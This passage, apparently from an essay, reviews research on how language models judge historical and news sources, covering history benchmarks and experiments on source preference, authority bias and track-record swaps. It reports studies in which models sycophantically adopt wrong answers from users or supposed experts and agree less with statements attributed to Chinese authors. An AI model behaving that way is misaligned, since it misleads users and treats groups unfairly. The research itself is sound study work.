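| *Matura*, 2024 | What are the names of the two republican offices in the last sentence of a text? | Recall, prompted by a text |
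| ProHist-Bench | What does the term *Gongshi* mean? | Recall |
| ProHist-Bench | How did entry inspections under the Qing dynasty prevent cheating? | Recall |
| HistBench | Which papyrus does a passage of ancient Greek come from? | Finding or recognising a source |
| HistBench | How was a man in an early eighteenth-century New England deed connected to the Native leader who conveyed the land? | Reading a source closely |

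The propaganda question comes closest to what historians do when they source a document, because the answer depends on who produced the two items and why. The eight models averaged 46% on it, far below their scores on the papers as a whole.

### Mistaking who is speaking

Economic historians increasingly use language models to label large numbers of old texts, for instance by political opinion or emotion. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, compared GPT-5.5's labels with their own on 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. Across six emotions, the model's labels matched theirs 94% of the time on average.

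That figure overstates how well the model did, because a model can agree about most paragraphs by leaving off a label that few of them need. The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds. GPT-5.5 scored 0.69 out of 1 overall and 0.60 for irony. Both scores are calculated as if the researchers' labels were correct. The researchers admit they couldn't prove this in advance, so they examined two of the disagreements closely.

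One passage comes from a letter by the royalist Thomas Forde, printed in 1660. Forde writes that the people who wanted Charles I dead now have reason to wish him alive, and are ready to engrave on his statue the motto *Utinam viveres* ("If only you were living"). The motto once stood on a statue of the Brutus who drove out Rome's kings. According to the Roman historian Suetonius, it appeared there when Caesar seemed about to become king. Forde was using a slogan against monarchy to mourn a king. Johansen and colleagues labelled the passage sad and ironic, while GPT-5.5 labelled it sad and angry.

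The other is from a 1647 pamphlet by Matthew Hopkins, who had led a witch-hunt in eastern England and was defending his methods. He sets out objections as numbered queries and answers each in turn. The paragraph that GPT-5.5 received starts near the end of one answer, where Hopkins claims that a witch sent the devil in the shape of a bear to kill him. It continues into the next query, an objection that courts condemn many poor people for natural marks on their bodies.

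GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph sad, while the researchers labelled it angry and fearful. They think the sadness comes from the query, which presents the case against Hopkins. If so, the model attributed his critics' feeling to Hopkins.

Sourcing includes keeping track of who is speaking, which matters especially when sources disagree, because a writer often states a claim to refute it. But the comparison put the model at a disadvantage, because Johansen and colleagues looked into the books, their authors' lives and the specialist literature, while GPT-5.5 had only a single paragraph. They acknowledge that much of the error may come from this missing context. A historian with only the same paragraph might not have recognised the line from Suetonius either. Search assistants often have only fragments like these, so the errors are relevant to how people use models, even if a model with the whole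 pamphlet would have avoided them.

### Memory and documents

Historians disagree about how good the models are. Hutchinson's *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five benchmarks and argues that performance collapses when the questions were not in the training data, cover global rather than Western history, or require open-ended rather than multiple-choice answers. He concludes that models are good at recognising patterns, but that even the most advanced ones cannot reason historically.

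Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had come to a more favourable view by January 2025. Willison (2025) describes Breen's trials of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in *The leading AI models are now very good historians*. The models could transcribe and translate sixteenth-century Italian handwriting and Mexican medical recipes from the 1770s.

Breen also gave o1 a set of quotations in which the philosopher William James mentions Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, and the model suggested useful ways to interpret them. When he asked for its most innovative arguments, he got roughly what a class of graduate students would come up with, "high level and well-informed, but predictable".

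Breen supplied the documents, as Willison stresses, but some of the best-known evidence of weakness comes from tests of memory. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) covers 600 historical societies. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, the questions are about whether a society had a certain characteristic in a certain period, and GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B each scored about 53%.

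These questions test recall, because they come with no documents from which a model could work out the answers. A model could score badly on them and still be good at judging documents, as Wineburg's medievalist was despite his poor quiz score. The scores are also too old to support claims about current models.

Part of Hutchinson's argument, submitted in November 2025, is now outdated. Language models can now reason about history, at least at the level of a school-leaving examination. Many *Matura* questions are open-ended, and the best models from 2026 answer nearly all of them correctly. Weaker models scored up to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the gap was negligible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

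Hutchinson's point about less familiar history has held up better, though Poland is a weak test of it. On ProHist-Bench, models did worse on the Liao and Jin dynasties, which left fewer texts, than on the Tang, Song and Ming. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Breen's remark about predictable ideas is older still and may not apply to current models. The *Matura* results support his finding that models can interpret documents they are given.

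### Contradictions in an examination

Examiners need questions whose answers they can mark, so they tend to settle any conflict between sources before students see them. The 2024 *Matura*, for example, includes a poster for a referendum in communist Poland and a second source with the actual results. Students have to say whether the question on the poster received the most yes votes.

The referendum appears to be the one held in 1946, when the authorities published false results. The examiners told the students which figures were real, so the students didn't have to decide which to believe and why, as a historian of the period would.

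A bad examination result is easier to interpret than a good one. A model that can't work out which of three documents is the oldest will have trouble telling which of two reports copied the other. But someone can do well in examinations without asking where a claim comes from, like Wineburg's student with perfect grades who trusted the textbook most.

A model can also answer correctly from memory, particularly if it recognises the documents, as the models did with the three documents they had to put in order. None of the researchers swapped authors or dates between documents to see whether the answers changed.

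These tests also give little credit for suspending judgement. HistBench accepts only one answer to each exact-match question, and a *Matura* question that begins "Determine which" requires a decision. A student who answered that the sources don't settle the matter would normally lose the mark, though that is probably the best answer to the question of who fired the first shot at Lexington.

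## Which kinds of source language models believe

To test whether a document's author affects a model's answer, researchers have to keep the claim fixed and change only the name on it. None of the history tests did this, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did. In these experiments, a model "believes" one source more than another if its answer moves further towards a claim when that source's name is on it.

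### Invented names on invented facts

Schuster and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of a source's type, such as newspaper or government office, apart from anything a model had learned about a particular outlet or fact, so they used invented sources and facts. They took 373 fictional people, places, organisations, events, buildings, products and artworks from an existing dataset and produced plausible alternatives for their attributes, for instance by moving a date of birth by up to a year. Each of the 7,440 conflicts is a pair of tables about the same entity that differ in a single value. They used tables so that writing style couldn't affect the result.

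There are four types of source. The newspapers have names that follow common American patterns, such as "The [fictional place] Herald". The government offices have names such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, the social media users have names such as @GrantedMortal7505, and the private people have common American first and last names. When tested, the models identified a source's type from its name at least 98% of the time.

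In the main experiment, a model read both tables, a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?" and two possible answers, A and B. It had to reply with one letter. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability of each letter rather than the reply, which also picks up cases where a name makes an answer more likely without making it the winner. They did this once without sources and once with a source on each table, and took the difference:

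source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is A's share of the probability that the model gives to A and B together. Suppose table A gives 15 October 1986 and table B gives 14 August 1987. Without sources, the model gives A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.32, so A's share is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. With the Civil Registry's name on table A and a social media user's on table B, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.20, and A's share rises to 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The preference for the registry is 0.75 − 0.60, or 15 percentage points.

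Even without names, the model in this example leaned towards the first table, and many real models also lean towards one position. Subtracting the share without names removes that lean. The researchers also ran every pair in reverse order. If the registry's date comes second and has a share of 0.40 without names and 0.51 with them, the preference in that order is 0.11, and the average over both orders is 0.13.

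### Governments, newspapers, then individuals

The 13 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All of them favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models overall favoured government, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media users. The overall order stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions, used numbers instead of letters for the answers, or drew less attention to the sources.

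For a date of birth, this order is sensible. A civil registry exists to record births, while the person behind an anonymous account has no obvious way of knowing the date. A historian would also ask how each source got the date, but the model had only the source's name. The order won't suit every claim. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The experiment also can't show whether following the ranking leads to more correct answers, because the facts are fictional and neither date is true.

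The order of sources can be consistent even when the differences between them are small. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government source gained 29.6 percentage points against a table with no source, but only 3.4 points against a social media user. For that model, having a named source mattered much more than whether the source was a government or a social media user. Repeating the less credible source's table could also reverse the order.

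When two newspapers disagreed, all 13 models favoured the one with the larger circulation, and when two social media users disagreed, they favoured the one with more followers. To test whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, the researchers changed the label "circulation" to "Article ID" and kept the numbers the same. The preference disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding to popularity itself. Circulation is weak evidence that a newspaper has a date right, although a large newspaper may have more staff to check it.

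Personal details had much weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people, people with academic titles, and newspapers from the same place as the subject.

### Declining to choose, and naming the better source

A forced choice can make a model look more decisive than it might otherwise be, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without sources, this is the right answer, because nothing in two anonymous tables favours either value. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half of the probability on average (59%), and seven models gave it less than 3%.

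Naming the sources barely changed the probability of abstention in most models, although it should make abstention less likely by giving a model some reason to choose, at least when a registry contradicts a stranger. The probability fell from 59% to 46% in Qwen2.5 32B but rose from 30% to 40% in the larger Qwen2.5 72B. Abstention in these models doesn't seem to depend much on whether the evidence settles the question. When allowed to abstain, 11 models still ranked the sources in the same order as when they had to choose.

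The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour for 15 contrasts, such as newspaper against private person or older against younger person. With 13 models, that made 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference favoured the same source as its behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, about a fifth, the model stated a clear preference for one source but its behaviour clearly favoured the other.

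The reversals mostly involved models whose behaviour had been unusual. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older people when resolving conflicts, and both stated the opposite preference when asked. Stated preferences therefore make the models look more alike than they are. A researcher who only asks a model which sources it trusts could get the direction of its preference wrong, so recognition and use need separate tests.

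### Real news sites and numerical claims

Invented newspapers have no record of getting things right or wrong. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond to the reliability of real outlets. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, uses 132 news sites, with reliability scores that combine ratings from several organisations. The sites are divided into six equal groups, based on three levels of popularity and two of reliability. Popularity and reliability often go together, and this grouping makes it possible to separate their effects.

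In each trial, a model answers a question with a number, reads that a certain site gave some other number, and then answers again. The questions include trivia, real search queries, results from American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. To create each claim, the researchers multiplied the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, and attributed the result to a site that had never made the claim.

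One of the paper's examples, the number of countries in Africa (54), shows how the measures work. Suppose a model first answers 50, then reads that a site gave the answer as 27, and changes its answer to 40. The size of its update is |50 − 40| = 10.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability score. Rank correlation compares the order of the updates with the order of the scores. A value of 1 means that more reliable sites always produced larger updates, and 0 means no relation.

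Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of the update and how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

For the claim of 27, this is |50 − 54| − |27 − 54| = 4 − 27 = −23, so the model should barely move. For a claim of 54, it is 4 − 0 = 4, so the model should move further.

Correct defence is how often a model keeps a first answer that was right after reading a false claim.

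Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment was close to zero everywhere. A selection of the results, without any special instructions, gives the range:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | −0.007 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
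| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

The models mostly ignored which site had made a claim. The size of their updates had a correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Popularity therefore mattered slightly more than reliability, but both correlations are tiny, and even popularity accounts for only about half of one per cent of the variation in the ranks.

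The correlation could be low because the answers range from small counts to national statistics in the billions. The size of an update therefore depends heavily on the question, which could hide an effect of the source. A second calculation avoids this by comparing updates on the same question with the same claim. The more reliable site produced the larger update 51% or 52% of the time, where 50% is chance, so reliability still made little difference.

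Another possibility is that the models sensibly discounted hearsay, since they had only a user's word that the site had made the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini either that a web search had verified the attribution or that the claim came from a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037.

The other two measures are weaker evidence of how a model weighs sources. Truth discernment partly measures knowledge, because a model can assess how far a claim is from the truth only by using what it has already learned. A model that never changed its answer would have a perfect score for correct defence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that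 standard, which historians also follow, source discernment is the fairest of the three measures, and the one on which all the models did badly.

### What size and instructions changed

Newer and larger models were mostly better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones. GPT-5 scored 0.22 on truth discernment, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o, and kept its correct answers more often. But its source discernment was lower, at 0.032 compared with 0.06. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that size and recency don't improve source discernment. That fairly summarizes the whole set, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored somewhat higher than their smaller versions while still remaining near zero.

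They suggest that a model with better general reasoning can tell whether a number is plausible, whereas judging a site takes specific knowledge about it. Training may not supply that knowledge or keep it up to date.

Source discernment rose slightly, to 0.089, when the prompt told models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering and to update more for reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the official scores, so they had some information about the sites' reliability that they weren't using without the prompt. Their updates followed their own ratings more closely, with a correlation of 0.46. But the models rated each site after seeing the claim, so an implausible number may have lowered the site's rating.

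Another prompt told the models to treat the task as Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical method for revising a belief based on evidence. This also improved source discernment, but it made the models change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones. Asking models to reason step by step improved the truth-related measures. Telling them to check whether their first answer had been right helped them keep correct answers.

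### How both results can be true

Models consistently rank a newspaper above a private person but can't tell a good newspaper from a bad one. The two tasks require different knowledge. In Schuster and colleagues' test, words such as "Registry" and "Herald" reveal the type of source, so a model needs only a general association between that type and credibility. The sites in Learn2Discern are all news sites, so to tell them apart a model has to know each site's record, which the name rarely reveals.

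The models also differed in what they already knew. Schuster and colleagues' models knew nothing about the fictional people, so they had only the sources' names to go on. The models in Learn2Discern had already given an answer from memory. They often kept it regardless of the source, and in 20% of trials they kept a wrong answer.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. A name that raises a probability from 0.60 to 0.65 counts as a preference in the first experiment, but the same small effect might leave the final number in the second unchanged. So the first experiment shows that types of source have a consistent influence, and the second shows that an outlet's reliability has almost no influence on the model's final number.

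Models do distinguish between real outlets in other tasks. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models two versions of the same news story under different outlets' names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences. In another test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the choices, and telling the models not to favour any source did little to stop this.

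Choosing an article is different from accepting what it says. The request for high standards invites the model to judge the outlet, while in Learn2Discern it only has to give a number. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) also studied choices, and found that 12 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, selected the same product, hotel or academic paper more often when it carried the name of a site they favoured. A model can therefore have strong associations with an outlet's name that affect what it shows a user, even if the outlet's reliability does not affect which facts it accepts.

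Some of these associations fit the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models choosing between research papers picked one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. Historians make a similar judgement when they ask whether a source is in a position to know. The models handled other credentials less sensibly. Some favoured outlets with fewer followers, while others favoured those with more. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment uniformly favoured popular sources, but that result may depend on the task.

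Other labels influence models in ways no historian would defend. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models judge 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. The models largely agreed with each other when they had no information about who wrote the statements. Attributing the same statements to Chinese people lowered all four models' agreement with them, most of all for DeepSeek Reasoner, which is made by a Chinese company. An author's nationality can matter to a historian, for example when the author has a stake in a national dispute, but it is prejudice to agree less with Chinese authors across topics in general.

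### When the text states how reliable a source is

None of the models in the two main studies is current. The newest in Learn2Discern is GPT-5, and Schuster and colleagues used only open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having the models write answers, so the models could not reason step by step. Numerical questions also exclude much of what historians argue about, such as who was responsible for an event.

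Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to more recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). To questions that a model had answered correctly, they added a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a source such as the user, a friend, a professor or a standard textbook. The models followed credible sources such as textbooks far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the professor's more often than to the user's.

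In one version, the sentence said the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed the source more often as the figure rose. They can therefore respond to reliability when the text states it, which the text in Learn2Discern never did. Shapira and colleagues didn't name real outlets, so their results don't show whether newer models have become better at judging a site from its name alone.

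The models also differed in how readily they changed their answers. In a wider comparison, which included some questions the models had first got wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus was much harder to mislead, but it also accepted far fewer corrections from good sources. A model can therefore have a low rate of accepting false claims because it rarely changes its answers, as well as because it judges sources well.

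Studies of expert labels have found similar results. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models followed answers attributed to human experts more than those attributed to other language models, even when the experts were wrong. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical problems. The more expertise the endorser of a wrong answer was said to have, the more often the models accepted it and the more confident they became.

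The models in these experiments deferred to sources that were only labelled as experts, although they had already answered correctly or could work out the answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a single note from a supposedly verified source overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. Deferring to an expert is often reasonable, and a historian who knew nothing else about a medical question would probably do the same.

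A historian would treat such a label as another claim to check, since anyone can describe a source as verified. Shapira and colleagues compared an answer from a lookup tool with a user's statement that the tool had given that answer. The user's statement influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool's actual output.

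## Recognising the better source and acting on it

Nearly any language model, if asked, will say that an encyclopedia is more reliable than fan fiction, but that knowledge doesn't always affect its answers. In several experiments, models correctly judged the reliability of two sources and then answered as if both were equally reliable.

This gap is less strange in a model than it would be in a person, because a model treats each request as a new text to continue. To say which source is better, it needs only what it has learned about encyclopedias and fan fiction. But it can answer a question about a government agency's budget by copying a figure from any document that has one, without comparing the documents. Correctly naming the better source in one request therefore shows that the model can judge the sources, but not that it did so when answering the other.

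Training may contribute to the problem. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that models learn from text that mostly doesn't say where each document came from, and that they seldom see two documents on the same subject together. Models therefore have little opportunity to learn that they should use the source to decide between two claims.

To test recognition and use separately, researchers ask the model which source is better in one request and ask the factual question in another. That way, the prompt for the factual question doesn't include the model's verdict on the sources.

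### Britannica against fan fiction

Ahdritz and Kleiman's Synthetic Media Literacy test uses documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model can know the answers already. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, the forums Reddit and 4chan, a fan fiction site, and a rambling conspiracy text with no author. Each document has a matching web address or is marked as unknown. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a short story about a mother seeking care for her son gives it as $9.5 billion.

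There are three tasks. In "ignoring dubious sources", the only document that answers the question is always a bad source, so the model should decline to answer. In "resolving contradictions", a good and a bad source give different figures, and the model should give the good source's figure. In "active filtering", the model writes a summary from a good and a bad source and should leave out anything that appears only in the bad one. Irrelevant web pages surround these documents. The model's instructions are to "evaluate the quality of sources and discard those that are less trustworthy".

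These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if there was one, was Britannica:

| Model | Fan fiction only | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 100% | 14% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2% | 34% |
| o3 | 100% | 3% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7% | 7% |

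Every model made errors more than 35% of the time when its only source was a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 37% when the source was a 4chan post, and most of the others repeated the bad source's figure nearly every time.

The task is a little unfair. The instruction to discard the "less trustworthy" sources suggests a comparison, but the models had no better source to compare the document with. The reply also had to be either an answer or "I don't know", which left no room to note, as a historian might, that the figure comes from a short story. Still, a budget mentioned in a short story is not evidence of a real budget, so "I don't know" was the obvious reply.

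Models did much better when two sources disagreed. Picking one of the two figures at random would be wrong half the time. Llama 3.3 70B came close to that, at 46%, when the *New York Times* contradicted Reddit, but o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time with any pair of sources. The models evidently could tell the sources apart, and a contradiction seems to make them use that ability. In experiments by Braasch and colleagues, contradictions similarly led human readers to look at who was speaking.

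Some models' answers also depended on the order of the documents. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the earlier document, and GPT-4o often favoured the later one. When a Wikipedia document conflicted with a Reddit one, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points more accurate if the Wikipedia document came second.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models that reason before they answer do much better on all three tasks. Their results clearly support this only for contradictions. With a single bad source, o3 repeated the figure as often as GPT-4o did, and its summaries drew more on fan fiction than GPT-4o's did.

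Sometimes a model judges a source correctly in its reasoning, then fails to apply that judgement in its answer. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reasoning by noting that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used only if another source corroborated it. No other source corroborated the story, but the model's draft still mentioned grants for local projects, which only the story describes, and its final summary named the story's invented Climate Resilience Grant Program.

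In a version with real news, Ahdritz and Kleiman took 413 pairs of articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and added a conflicting detail to each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters version 24% of the time, nearly always because it answered "I don't know". When they asked it to explain, it wrote that Colin Powell's shirt was yellow in one article and pink in the other, and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. Its instructions were to discard the worse source, so it failed to act on what it had recognised, although declining to answer is much safer than repeating the wrong colour.

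The newest models in the test date from the spring of 2025, so these scores don't describe current models. The test also mixes clues to a document's reliability from its web address, style and format. A cleaner experiment would change only the source's reliability.

### Exchanging two sources' track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran such an experiment on 13 models, some of them much newer. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios about everyday matters such as schedules, permissions and the location of objects. Each scenario includes the sources' track records, so the task requires no prior knowledge of them.

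In one example, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or lower cabinet, and the model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The text lists eight earlier cases in which someone checked the observers' reports. One observer was right in seven and the other in four.

The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and, separately, where the binder is. Then they exchange the two records, leave everything else as it was, and ask again. If one observer supports answer A and the other supports answer B, the swap effect is:

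swap effect = P(B | B's observer has the better record) − P(B | A's observer has the better record)

P(B) is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses B. If a model chooses B in 70% of scenarios when B's observer has the better record, and in 30% when A's observer has it, the swap effect is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. A model that always sides with the better record has a swap effect of 100 points. A swap effect of 0 means that exchanging the records does not change P(B).

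The next table gives results from the 300 most closely matched scenarios. Columns after the first percentage are in percentage points. "Event time" is the effect of changing when a reported event happened. "Text order" is the effect of changing which report comes first on the page, and negative values mean that models favoured the later text.

| Model | Named the better record | Swap effect | Event time | Text order |
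|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All six models could say which observer had been right more often, but they ranged from ignoring that fact completely to always acting on it. Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect was still 0.7 when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which it had named the better record correctly both times, so occasional failures of recognition don't explain the low scores. The order of the text affected the model far more, although order is not evidence.

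Naming the better record is easy, however, and some models did badly at the slightly harder task of recognising when two observers had equal records. Qwen3.5-27B never identified a tie. When both observers had been right in seven cases, GPT-5.4 identified the tie only 4% of the time, although it nearly always counted each observer's correct reports accurately. Grok 4.3 identified every tie.

Zhang and colleagues don't count either answer about the binder as correct, because the evidence leaves the matter open. A short calculation gives an idea of how a model ought to respond. Suppose the binder can be in only two places and the records reflect how accurate the observers really are. The odds in favour of the better observer's answer are then:

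(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7

Without the trusted record from 10:00, a model that has to choose should side with the better observer every time at odds of 7 to 1, which would give a swap effect of 100. With the record, someone who thinks binders stay put nine times out of ten starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the earlier place, and could reasonably stay with it even when the better observer says the binder has moved. A swap effect somewhat below 100 is therefore defensible, but an effect of 0 across 300 scenarios and 12 kinds of fact is much harder to defend.

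The comparison between models is not quite even, because the open models, including the Qwen ones, answered without writing out any reasoning, while the commercial models ran at their providers' usual settings. Reasoning first helped models with contradictions in the SMeL Test, so it might also help Qwen3.8-27B here.

All six models answered at least 97% of questions correctly when a further trusted record stated where the binder was at 14:00. A benchmark made up only of questions with a settled answer would have given them nearly equal scores and would not have shown the differences in how they treat their sources.

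### Two reports from one observation

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models notice that two reports come from the same original observation. One test used every combination of two options for the observers' records, how clearly the evidence identified the object, and whether the reports came from one original observation or two. This last factor changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but changed GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.4.

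GPT-5.4 follows lineage and nearly ignores track records, so it looks like the reverse of GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol's lineage effect of 0.7 points doesn't show that it ignores lineage. In this test, its choices changed by 94.3 points depending on whether the observers had good or mediocre records. That leaves at most 100 − 94.3 = 5.7 points for the average effect of any other factor, so the effect of lineage would be small here even if GPT-6 Sol does take it into account.

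Another test starts with one messenger passing on an observation, then makes one change at a time. First, the messenger repeats the report. Next, a second messenger passes on the same observation. Finally, the second messenger passes on a separate observation instead, which is the only change that adds evidence.

| Model | Repeated report | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
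|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

Here GPT-6 Sol clearly responded to lineage, though less than GPT-5.4 did. It also gave a claim less weight when the claim was merely repeated, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 gave it more. GPT-5.4 behaved most like a careful historian, because it changed its answer when a new observation came in but hardly at all in response to the repetition or the extra messenger. However, its answer hardly depended on which observer had usually been right. Someone who had tested only how it handles copied reports, which other experiments examine, would have greatly overrated its judgement of sources.

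### Restating the facts and adding a rule

If a model is given a source's record but doesn't use it, changing the text may help. Zhang and colleagues tested four additions on three Qwen models, placing each just before the final question in all 500 scenarios. The first restated the relevant facts in a paragraph: who reported what, each observer's record, the quality of the evidence, its lineage and the time of the event. The second put the same facts in a structured list. The third added a rule to the list, telling the model to consider those factors and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent. The rule didn't specify which answer to choose. The fourth, for comparison, was irrelevant text about as long as the list.

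The swap effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Original text | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Structured list | List and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both larger models, although it added no new information. Arranging the facts in a list made no reliable further difference to the swap effect. The rule increased the swap effect by far the most, by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B. These models could evidently use a track record when told that it mattered.

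The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, still ignored the records. It did follow other parts of the rule, which raised the effect of lineage on its choices from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

A change that improved one kind of judgement could make another worse. Restating the facts lowered the effect of lineage from 59.4 to 44.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 28.6 to 14.8 in Qwen3.6-27B, and adding the rule to the list raised it to 73.4 and 44.8, respectively. Even the irrelevant text cut Qwen3.5-27B's dependence on text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points, possibly because the last report no longer came right before the question.

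Zhang and colleagues never added the rule to the original text without the list, so its effect on its own is uncertain. A short general instruction might work less well when the relevant facts are scattered over several pages. They also didn't test the rule on Qwen3.8-27B. In a separate test on 300 scenarios, adding the exact number of correct reports for each observer raised the swap effect to more than 20 points in the two older 27B models but left it at 0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

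### When a model checks one source and distrusts them all

A model that follows an instruction to be critical may also give less weight to good evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a number. In one case, an analyst says a company keeps 49% of its customers, while the other sources say about 82%. The analyst cites a study of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossible, because a sample of that size should give one about four percentage points wide.

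They measured the analyst's influence on the model's own estimate like this:

influence = (estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

If the model estimates 55%, the influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82, so the estimate is most of the way from 82% to the analyst's 49%.

When the models reviewed the analyst's claim alone, they identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, they mostly let it pass. Across this and two similar topics, adding impossible statistics to a description of a plausible method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%.

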